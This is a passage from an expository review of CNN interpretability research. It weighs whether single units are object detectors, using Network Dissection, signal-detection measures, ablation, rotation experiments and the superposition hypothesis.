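The names still depend on which concepts Broden includes. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit will score badly if it matches something missing from that list. The program labeled one unit in the fourth convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet "crosswalk", while people had labeled it "horizontal lines". Naming a unit after its best match can also hide a second match. In a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids.

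In the 2017 rating test, which used only top images, raters accepted 71% of the program's names for the 194 conv5 units, compared with 91% of the human-written ones. The program did better on objects, at 75%, than on textures, at 39%.

### The airplane unit

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to a VGG-16 trained to classify 365 kinds of scene. They marked the top 1% of positions instead of the top 0.5%, and took the labels from a segmentation program, which outlines objects automatically, instead of from people. Each unit could match any of 1,825 concepts, and the cut-off for a match was again an IoU of 4%.

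The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 93 distinct concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units could match the same concept, as happened with "airplane" and "head". Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer object classes (28) but slightly more parts (25).

One of the airplane units, number 150, had an IoU of 9.0%. The network's training labels did not include "airplane", although five of its scene classes, including "runway" and "hangar", involved aviation.

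A score of 9.0% seems very poor for a detector. If the marked and labelled regions have the same total area, only about 17% of the pixels the unit marks are on airplanes, and it marks only about 17% of airplane pixels. At the 4% cut-off, both figures would be about 8%.

However, a unit can't realistically reach an IoU of 100%. The threshold makes it mark about 1% of all pixels, however rare airplanes are. If airplanes covered 0.2% of the pixels, a unit that marked all of them would still have to mark four times as much elsewhere, so its IoU couldn't exceed 20%. For very common things, the unit marks too few pixels to cover them. If walls covered 10% of the pixels, a unit that marked only walls could reach 10% at most. The unit's coarse grid of 14 × 14 positions also prevents it from following an outline closely.

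The labels are also imperfect, since the segmentation program that produces them has an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects. In the earlier experiments with human labels, the best bus and airplane units of two deeper networks, ResNet and DenseNet, scored above 25%, considerably better than unit 150.

The 4% cut-off is therefore a convention for counting matches, not the point where a unit becomes reliable. Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that a different cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The method is therefore good for comparing networks, but the count of 51 object classes would change with a stricter cut-off.

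### The case against calling them detectors

Gale and colleagues tested more directly whether the units are detectors, using measures from signal-detection theory. They showed about 1.3 million photographs to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Leaving out the network's mistakes probably made the units look like better detectors than they are. They then compared several measures of selectivity for ImageNet's classes across about 5,200 units in conv5 and the first two fully connected layers.

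At the threshold that gives the Monarch butterfly unit a precision of 98%, its hit rate is only 5%. The other butterflies were spread over the unit's whole range of activations, and 72 of the 1,241 didn't activate it at all.

The unit detects more butterflies when its threshold is lower. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold using informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the invented lamp unit, informedness is 0.06, 0.39 and 0.70 at the three thresholds, and the low threshold scores highest. The butterfly unit's highest informedness was 0.82, but at that threshold more than 99% of the photographs that activated the unit did not show Monarchs.

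This figure is the share of photographs above the threshold that don't show a Monarch, or one minus the precision, although Gale and colleagues call it a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate in the usual sense was much lower. Since 5.8% of the butterflies had an activation of zero, the hit rate was at most about 94%, so an informedness of 0.82 means the false-alarm rate was at most about 12%. But there were 580 other photographs for every Monarch, so a rate of 12% would mean about 86,000 false alarms and fewer than 1,200 hits.

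The other units they analysed did no better:

- No unit responded more strongly to every photograph of one class than to all other photographs.
- The best unit by a related measure ranked only 8% of Monarchs above the strongest photograph of anything else.
- At the threshold with the highest informedness, at least 96% of the photographs above it were wrong for every unit.

They also criticise a measure that compares the average activation for one class with the average for all the others:

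(μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 units scored above 0.9 on this measure. The score can be high even if a unit gives many false alarms, because photographs that don't activate the unit lower the other average. The butterfly unit, which scored 0.92, had an activation of exactly zero for nearly 600,000 photographs.

Different measures can lead to different names for the same unit. Volunteers named one conv5 unit's activation-maximization images "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". Such agreement among volunteers was rare in conv5, where at least 80% of viewers saw a common object in the synthetic images for 4.3% of units, compared with 59.3% of the class scores in the last layer.

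Gale and colleagues tested units that Network Dissection had classified as object detectors. In each of three networks, two GoogLeNets and a VGG-16, they took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" and tested it on ImageNet photographs, which include school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. Buses activated these units more strongly on average than other things, but only 0%, 27% and 53% of the 60 photographs that activated each unit most were of buses. They concluded that networks of this kind "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers".

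### How strong is that case?

The tests on AlexNet scored each unit as a detector of a single ImageNet class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and divides dogs into breeds such as Pomeranian and Afghan hound. Suppose it had 100 breeds with the same number of photographs each, and a unit detected dogs perfectly. For any one breed, 99% of the photographs that activated the unit would count as false alarms. A perfect wheel detector would also fail, because wheels appear in photographs of many classes. So some units may have scored low because the classes were too narrow to describe what they detect.

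This objection doesn't justify the names, though. If the butterfly unit responds to anything orange and black, "Monarch detector" is wrong even if the unit is very consistent. The objection is also weaker for the bus units, because Gale and colleagues counted three kinds of bus. Still, the study tested only a few units from the newer networks, and it did not test the Places-CNN whose lamp and bed units had popularized the idea of object detectors.

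The best evidence for the units comes from Bau and colleagues' 2020 study, which took airplane unit 150 from a network trained only on scenes and tested it on ImageNet photographs. A threshold on the unit's highest activation separated the two airplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the hit rate and the share of non-airplane photographs correctly excluded, so guessing would give 50%.

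Unit 150, which Bau and colleagues call an airplane detector, has a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, equivalent to an informedness of 0.71. By this measure, it is slightly worse than the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues say isn't a detector. The two groups' evidence hardly conflicts. If unit 150 has a hit rate of 85.6% and a false-alarm rate of 14.4%, and two in every 1,000 photographs show airplanes, about 99% of the photographs above its threshold show something else.

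Which measure is more useful depends on how the unit is used. Unit 150 detects airplanes poorly on its own, but the network combines it with 511 other units in the same layer. At those rates, an activation above the threshold raises the odds of an airplane about sixfold, which is valuable evidence if other units respond to runways or open sky.

### What happens when a unit is removed

A unit could match airplanes well without affecting the network's answers. Researchers test whether units affect the answers by ablating them, which means forcing their output to zero.

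Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units one at a time. Earlier that year, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues had reported that removing highly selective units reduced overall accuracy no more than removing others, and suggested that studying such units might be misleading. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the overall accuracy result, but also looked at each class separately.

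One conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes had beds in its top images. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. Such losses barely change overall accuracy, since a 50-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.14 points.

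For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, the worst result for any unit is likely to look bad partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random weighted mixtures of units, which reduced accuracy on individual classes less. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, whereas removing random units made almost no difference.

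In the examples, the damage from removing a unit matches the unit's name. Zhou and colleagues also tested this systematically by training a simple classifier to predict which scene class a unit's removal would hurt most, based on the unit's IoU with each of the Network Dissection concepts. On units from two networks that it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among 365 classes, so the concepts a unit overlaps with do help predict its role. However, the classifier used all of the unit's IoU scores, not just the best match that gives the unit its name.

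This specialisation also depends on the training method. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout on conv5, randomly switching off half of its channels at each training step. Removing any single unit afterwards did much less damage to the class it affected most. Far fewer units matched a concept, and the network's accuracy was 2% lower.

Bau and colleagues' 2020 study removed groups of units from its VGG-16 without retraining it. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing just these four reduced the balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger groups gave the following results:

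| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 scene classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy for ski resorts and 0.27% for all the classes. The units were ranked on training photographs and tested on separate ones, so the results don't just reflect picking the units that happened to do best. Across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

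### Does ablation support the names?

These experiments show that the network relies on particular units to recognise particular scenes, which is good evidence that the match between units and objects is more than a coincidence. But they show what the network uses a unit for, which isn't quite the same as what the unit responds to. A unit that responded to any large white area would also help to recognise ski resorts, and removing it would do the same damage as removing a true snow detector. Testing the unit on photographs of white sand or salt flats would show whether it responds to snow or to any large white area.

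Ablation also provides little evidence about misses and false alarms. Removing the bed unit lowered the network's accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points but did not eliminate it. Other units may also respond to beds, or the removed unit may have missed many of them. Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective units affects the matching classes most, but say they would expect this from units that respond to unknown features weakly correlated with an object.

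Bau and colleagues made invisible changes to a photograph of a ski resort that led the network to classify it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas in places where none of these objects appeared. Across 1,000 altered photographs, the units that changed most were those that mattered most to the original and new classes. Activity in a bed unit apparently contributes to the bedroom classification even when there is no bed in the picture. This supports the name as a description of the unit's role, but it also shows that the unit can produce serious false alarms.

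### Which senses of "detector" survive?

In the strictest sense, a detector responds more strongly to every example of its object than to anything else. Gale and colleagues found that none of the units they analysed came close to meeting this standard. They also offer a more reasonable one, that at some threshold a unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The invented lamp unit fails at all three thresholds, with too many misses at the high and medium ones and too many false alarms at the medium and low ones.

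It is less certain that every real unit fails this standard. Most of the figures for AlexNet come either from thresholds high enough to exclude nearly all false alarms or from the threshold that maximizes informedness, a threshold that tends to be low when a class is rare. A threshold in between could do better. But nobody has shown that the published "detectors" meet the standard, and the results for the butterfly and bus units make it seem unlikely that they do.

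The airplane unit is a detector only in a weaker sense, and "airplane indicator" would describe it more accurately. When it activates, an airplane is considerably more likely to be present, and the active region overlaps with airplanes more than with any other concept tested. The ablation results show that the network depends on units of this kind to recognise particular scenes.

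## Is the single unit the right thing to display?

The deconvnet, the patch grids and activation maximization all start with one chosen unit. They assume that a layer's units are its natural parts, so a person can interpret each one alone. In the ECCV version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that their method shows a single activation, "not the joint activity present in a layer".

A layer with 256 channels represents each position in the image with 256 numbers, and each filter in the next layer adds up many of them with different weights. A set of weights like this is called a direction. If two units output 5 and 10, the direction [0.6, 0.8] gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for every other unit. Researchers can rank photographs by any direction, just as they can by a single unit's activation, and it isn't obvious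 that single units will give more meaningful rankings.

### Random directions also give coherent rows

In December 2013, a month after the deconvnet appeared, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the two kinds of ranking. Fergus and Erhan were among the co-authors, so two of them were questioning an assumption behind their own earlier displays. For a single unit i, they looked for the image

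x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all x in I

and for a random direction v they looked for

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over all x in I

Here φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, and I is a set of images the network was not trained on. The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum, and eᵢ is the list of weights that picks out unit i alone. In both cases they displayed a row of images at or near the maximum.

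They did this for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, using the MNIST test images, and for AlexNet, using the ImageNet validation photographs. On MNIST, they described one unit as sensitive to a diagonal straight stroke and another to a round stroke at the bottom. They described one random direction as sensitive to a loop at the lower left and another to a round stroke at the top. The rows of AlexNet images also looked meaningful to them, both for single units and for random directions. They concluded that in the high layers, meaning belongs to the whole space of activations and not to single units. They compared this to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, where directions encode relations between words and the individual numbers probably mean little.

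If most random directions in a layer also produce nine photographs of one kind of thing, a grid of nine dogs is poor evidence that a single unit in that layer is specialized for dogs.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, and every photograph of a dog gives activations close to [9, 3], every car close to [3, 9], and every beach close to [2, 2].

| Direction | Dogs | Cars | Beaches | Top of the ranking |
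|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0], the first unit | 9 | 3 | 2 | Dogs |
| [0, 1], the second unit | 3 | 9 | 2 | Cars |
| [0.6, 0.8] | 7.8 | 9 | 2.8 | Cars |
| [0.8, −0.6] | 5.4 | −3 | 0.4 | Dogs |
| [−0.6, −0.8] | −7.8 | −9 | −2.8 | Beaches |

Every direction in the table gives a perfectly coherent row. Photographs of the same kind have similar activations, so if one scores highly, the others do too. The coherence comes from how the layer groups photographs, and the maps in *DeCAF* had already shown that real layers group them by category.

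Szegedy and colleagues judged coherence by eye, which is the weak point in the experiment. They give no score for it, and they don't report asking anyone to rate the rows without knowing which came from units. Two sets of rows can both look coherent even if one is much more coherent than the other. Some of their descriptions are also very flexible. They describe one unit as sensitive to an upper round stroke "or lower straight stroke", although its row consists almost entirely of 2s. MNIST contains images of only ten digits, so it is easy to get a row of similar shapes.

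Szegedy and colleagues also looked only at the top of each ranking, and they acknowledge that this doesn't explain how a unit or direction behaves on other images. They say the assumption they are testing concerns the last feature layer, whereas Girshick and colleagues displayed pool5 and Zeiler and Fergus displayed layers 2 to 5.

Even so, neither Zeiler and Fergus nor Girshick and colleagues had made the obvious comparison of putting rows from random directions beside the rows from their units.

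### How many units does it take to recognise a cow?

Seven months later, *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) measured how widely a CNN spreads the information about an object class. Girshick and Malik had both worked on R-CNN, which produced the best-known patch grids.

They borrow the term "grandmother cell" from neuroscience, where it means a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one specific thing, such as one's grandmother. They point out that nobody can identify such a unit from its top images, because a grandmother cell for cats would have to respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else.

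To look for such units, they cut the labelled objects out of the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs and ran them through AlexNet. For each of the 256 channels in pool5, they kept only the largest response at any position and calculated the channel's average precision for each of the 20 classes. Units that resembled grandmother cells existed for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, even the best channels made many mistakes once the threshold was low enough to find a modest share of the objects.

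They then counted how many channels a classifier needs. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 channels, ranked the channels by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top few. The table gives the number of channels that reached 50% and 90% of the full performance, for a network trained only on ImageNet:

| Class | Channels for 50% | Channels for 90% |
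|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the layer has a few units like grandmother cells but is mostly a distributed code, in which several features must be active together to tell classes apart. This agrees with what Girshick and colleagues suggested from their patch grids, but Agrawal and colleagues support it with numbers.

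The channel counts are rough. The experimenters tried 50, 80 and 100 channels but nothing in between, so a class listed at 80 may need only 51. Ranking channels by their weights also doesn't guarantee the best selection, and a better one might need fewer channels. The result for people looks better than it is, because "person" is the most common class in this collection and even an uninformative channel gets a higher average precision on a common class.

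Individual channels can be easy to name even when recognising a class takes 100 of them. A classifier might recognise a cow from horns, legs, brown patches and grass, with a separate unit for each. So the result is evidence against there being one unit per object class, but each unit could still have a meaning.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 most important channels for each class and found little overlap, except between related classes. They present this as further evidence of a distributed code, but it also fits a layer in which each class has its own group of specialized channels. Some overlap is unavoidable, because choosing 50 channels for each of 20 classes makes 1,000 selections from only 256 channels, or about four per channel.

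Another of their experiments casts doubt on ranking images by activation. They replaced every positive response with 1 and left the zeros alone, which removes the information about how strongly each unit responded. In the last layer before the class scores, the classifier's mean average precision on whole photographs fell only from 74.1% to 73.7%. In pool5 it fell from 65.6% to 60.8%, so the strength of a response matters somewhat more there. Most of the useful information is therefore in which units are active together. A patch grid selects images only by how strongly one unit responded and doesn't show which other units were active.

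### Do separately trained networks learn the same units?

Two networks that learn the same task should find roughly the same units if units are natural parts of the problem, and different ones if units are an arbitrary choice of directions. Yosinski, who had led the work on the Deep Visualization toolbox, tested this with a different group in *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). They trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

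For each unit in the first network, the group found the unit in the same layer of the second network whose activations correlated best with it over the ImageNet validation photographs. These are the shares of units for which even the best match had a correlation no higher than 0.5:

| Layer | Units without a match |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

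A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient threshold, since one unit then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. So most units in the upper convolutional layers, where researchers had reported units that responded to dog faces and whole objects, had no close counterpart in the second network.

But the matches that do exist are hard to explain if units are arbitrary. Suppose two networks had learned the same 96-dimensional space in conv1, with activations spread evenly in every direction, and each network's units were 96 perpendicular directions chosen at random. The best match for a typical unit would then have a correlation of only about 0.25. Real activations are spread less evenly, which could raise this figure, but probably not enough to explain why 83% of conv1 units had a match above 0.5.

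Li and colleagues suggest a middle position, that small sets of units cover the same subspaces in different networks, but the individual units within a set differ. A subspace here means all the weighted sums of the units in a set. For example, one network might represent human faces with six filters and another might represent the same range of faces with five, which leaves one filter without a partner. To test this idea, they predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that favoured using few units. The predictions used an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2, which they took as support for this view.

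This evidence comes from the first two layers. In conv3 to conv5, the predictions were poor even when they could use every unit, and Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. The upper layers may differ between networks, or the method may have failed to find the right weights.

A later study, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), looked for the smallest groups of units in two networks that match each other to within a set tolerance. It found very few small groups, even in layers close to the input, and concluded that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learns a similar representation in both networks. This seems to contradict the result for conv1, but matching to within a tolerance is a different test from a correlation above 0.5, so the two findings aren't directly comparable.

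Neither study undermines a well-tested label, because a unit in one network can respond reliably to lamps even if no other network has such a unit. But it would be risky to assume that scene classifiers in general have a lamp unit.

### Rotating the layer

In 2017, Bau and colleagues replied to Szegedy and colleagues by making the same comparison quantitatively. Their first hypothesis was that nameable concepts appear in most directions of a layer, so individual units are no more meaningful than other directions. Their second was that training aligns concepts with individual units, so random directions should match concepts less well.

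To decide between them, they took the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced them with 256 random directions. The new directions had to be perpendicular to each other and of equal length, which makes the change a rotation. With two units, one possible rotation is

- first new value: 0.6 × first unit + 0.8 × second unit
- second new value: −0.8 × first unit + 0.6 × second unit

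If the units output [5, 10], the new values are [11, 2]. The rotation loses no information, because running it backwards gives 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 5 and 0.8 × 11 + 0.6 × 2 = 10. If f(x) stands for the original activations, g for the rest of the network and Q for the rotation, then

g(f(x)) = g(QᵀQ f(x))

where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. A network that rotates the layer and then undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers as before. Any difference between the units and the new directions is therefore a difference in how well single directions line up with concepts, not in what the layer knows.

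They then ran Network Dissection on the original units and on the rotated ones and, for each set, counted the distinct concepts that matched at least one unit. The rotated layer had 80% fewer. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew as the rotation increased.

The extended account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, adds two checks. Zhou, Bau and their co-authors repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on ImageNet and on a newer set of scenes, and the number of concepts fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a scene network on top of a rotated pool5. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation. A network can therefore learn the task almost equally well from directions that are much harder to name.

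A rough calculation shows why rotation causes such a large drop if single units carry the concepts. In a random rotation of 256 units, even the new direction that weights a particular unit most heavily gives it a weight of only about 0.18. Suppose that all the units vary independently and by the same amount, and that an airplane raises one unit by 10 standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged. The airplane then raises the best new direction by only 1.8 standard deviations. Network Dissection marks only the top 0.5% of positions, which start at about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution, so it would miss most airplanes. If information about airplanes had instead been spread evenly over all 256 units, a random rotation would have made little difference. The large drop is therefore good evidence for the second hypothesis.

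It also suggests where Szegedy and colleagues went wrong. The random mixture whose top patches consistently showed heads, despite its weaker IoU, was one of these rotated directions. Anyone who looked only at the top patches would have seen no difference between this mixture and the best single unit for heads. Szegedy and colleagues were probably right that random directions give coherent rows, but such rows are so easy to get that they don't show that units and random directions are equivalent.

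### Better than random, but not the best

The size of the drop depends on the scoring. Because of the 4% cut-off, a concept whose best IoU falls from 5% to 3.9% disappears from the count, so an 80% drop in the number of concepts doesn't mean the average match became 80% worse.

More importantly, the experiment compares units only with random directions and doesn't search for good ones. Units could do much better than random directions and still be far from the best choice. Bau and colleagues don't claim that units are the best choice, and the extended account lists as a limitation that Network Dissection can't identify a group of units that jointly represents a concept.

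*Net2Vec* (2018) did search for good directions, by learning a set of weights for each concept that combined the conv5 filters of a network trained on ImageNet. It also varied how many filters the combination could use. For outlining objects, performance improved up to 16 filters. It peaked at 8 for materials and parts of objects, and at 128 for colours. Extra filters wouldn't have helped if the best single unit had been enough for a concept. For materials and parts, performance fell beyond 8 filters, which *Net2Vec* attributes to less stable learning, so these peaks may reflect the training as much as the network.

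Training plausibly favours single units to some extent, because a ReLU acts on each unit separately. If a layer outputs [5, −5] before the ReLU, it passes on [5, 0], but rotating that output first would change which values the ReLU removes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes the hypothesis that this encourages the network to align independent features with individual units.

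The alignment also depends on how the network is trained. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, slightly raised the accuracy of a scene-trained AlexNet but seemed to reduce the number of nameable units significantly. The extended account suggests that this may be because batch normalisation lets the network rotate its layers more easily during training. How easy a unit is to name therefore depends partly on design choices that have little to do with the images.

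### More features than units

Some units in the early displays responded to more than one kind of thing, which suggested that single units might not be the best directions in activation space to display. Girshick and colleagues showed one that responded to dog faces and dot arrays. Black and colleagues showed a unit in GoogLeNet that seems to respond to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. Li and colleagues had already asked in 2015 whether such polysemantic units are useful to the network or are imperfect features left by an incomplete search.

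The superposition hypothesis gives one reason why it could be useful to display directions that combine several units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the hypothesis as the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions almost perpendicular to each other. A layer with 256 units can have only 256 exactly perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular.

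An example based on one from Black and colleagues fits three features into two units. Suppose that a cat's ear activates only the first unit, a dog's nose activates only the second, and a car wheel activates both:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's ear | 1 | 0 |
| Dog's nose | 0 | 1 |
| Car wheel | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can still distinguish the three. A unit that computes max(first + second − 1, 0) responds only to the wheel, one that computes max(first − second, 0) responds only to the ear, and one that computes max(second − first, 0) responds only to the nose. But a patch grid for the first unit would show a mixture of ears and wheels, and a person might fail to find anything they have in common.

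With this arrangement, if an ear and a nose appear together, the activations are [1, 1] and the next layer responds as if there were a wheel. This matters less if the features are rare. If each one appears independently in 1% of images, an ear and a nose coincide in one image in 10,000, so there is about one false wheel for every hundred real ones. If each appeared in half of all images, false wheels would be a serious problem. The hypothesis therefore predicts more superposition when features are rare.

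*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the idea in very small networks, where the experimenters knew what the features were. Some of these networks had both clean and polysemantic units in the same layer, as real ones do. The paper also notes that GoogLeNet has more polysemantic units in its later layers. This fits the prediction, because later layers detect things like floppy ears, which are rarer in photographs than edges. The paper warns that some of its findings may not carry over to real networks, and that those about the geometry of the directions and how they develop during training are the least certain.

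An experiment in the extended account of Network Dissection is at least consistent with this. The group removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of units in conv5 from 256 to 768. Many more distinct concepts then matched a unit, although the accuracy hardly changed. One would expect this increase if concepts had been sharing units because there were too few, but a wider layer also has more chances to match a concept on the list. The number of distinct matched concepts didn't increase significantly further with 1,024 or 2,048 units. The group suggests that AlexNet may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that no further concepts would help it to recognise scenes.

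In the early displays, a row of patches that mixed dogs and dots was a curiosity, or a sign that the network hadn't finished learning. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a unit with mixed patches may be a poor place to look. The better approach is then to find the directions that separate dogs from dots, which may not correspond to any single unit.

### Labelling learned directions

Researchers now often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions while using only a few for each input. The deconvolutional model that Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus published in 2011 had a similar aim but rebuilt photographs instead of activations.

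Patch grids are still used when the thing displayed is a learned direction rather than a single unit. A direction needs a label, and the usual way to get one is to look at the inputs that activate it, as in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the 2026 study of bird photographs. Other researchers still label single units from their top images, as in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, also from 2026.

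Black and colleagues point out that learned directions can be polysemantic too, because some feature directions must overlap if a layer has more features than units. They also found that multiplying all of a layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar by the same number could change the network's answer to "cheetah", even though the direction of the activations stayed the same. This happens because a larger signal can switch on ReLUs in later layers. Black and colleagues propose describing a network by regions of its activation space in which the same ReLUs are active, but they admit that such regions are much harder to reason about than directions.

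The comparison with random directions that Szegedy and colleagues introduced for units is just as necessary for learned directions. If a learned direction's top nine patches all show birds' wings, that is weak evidence that the search found something special, because a random direction in the same layer might give patches that are just as similar to each other. A fair test would draw random directions from that layer, label them in the same way, and compare how well both sets of labels predict activations over all the images.
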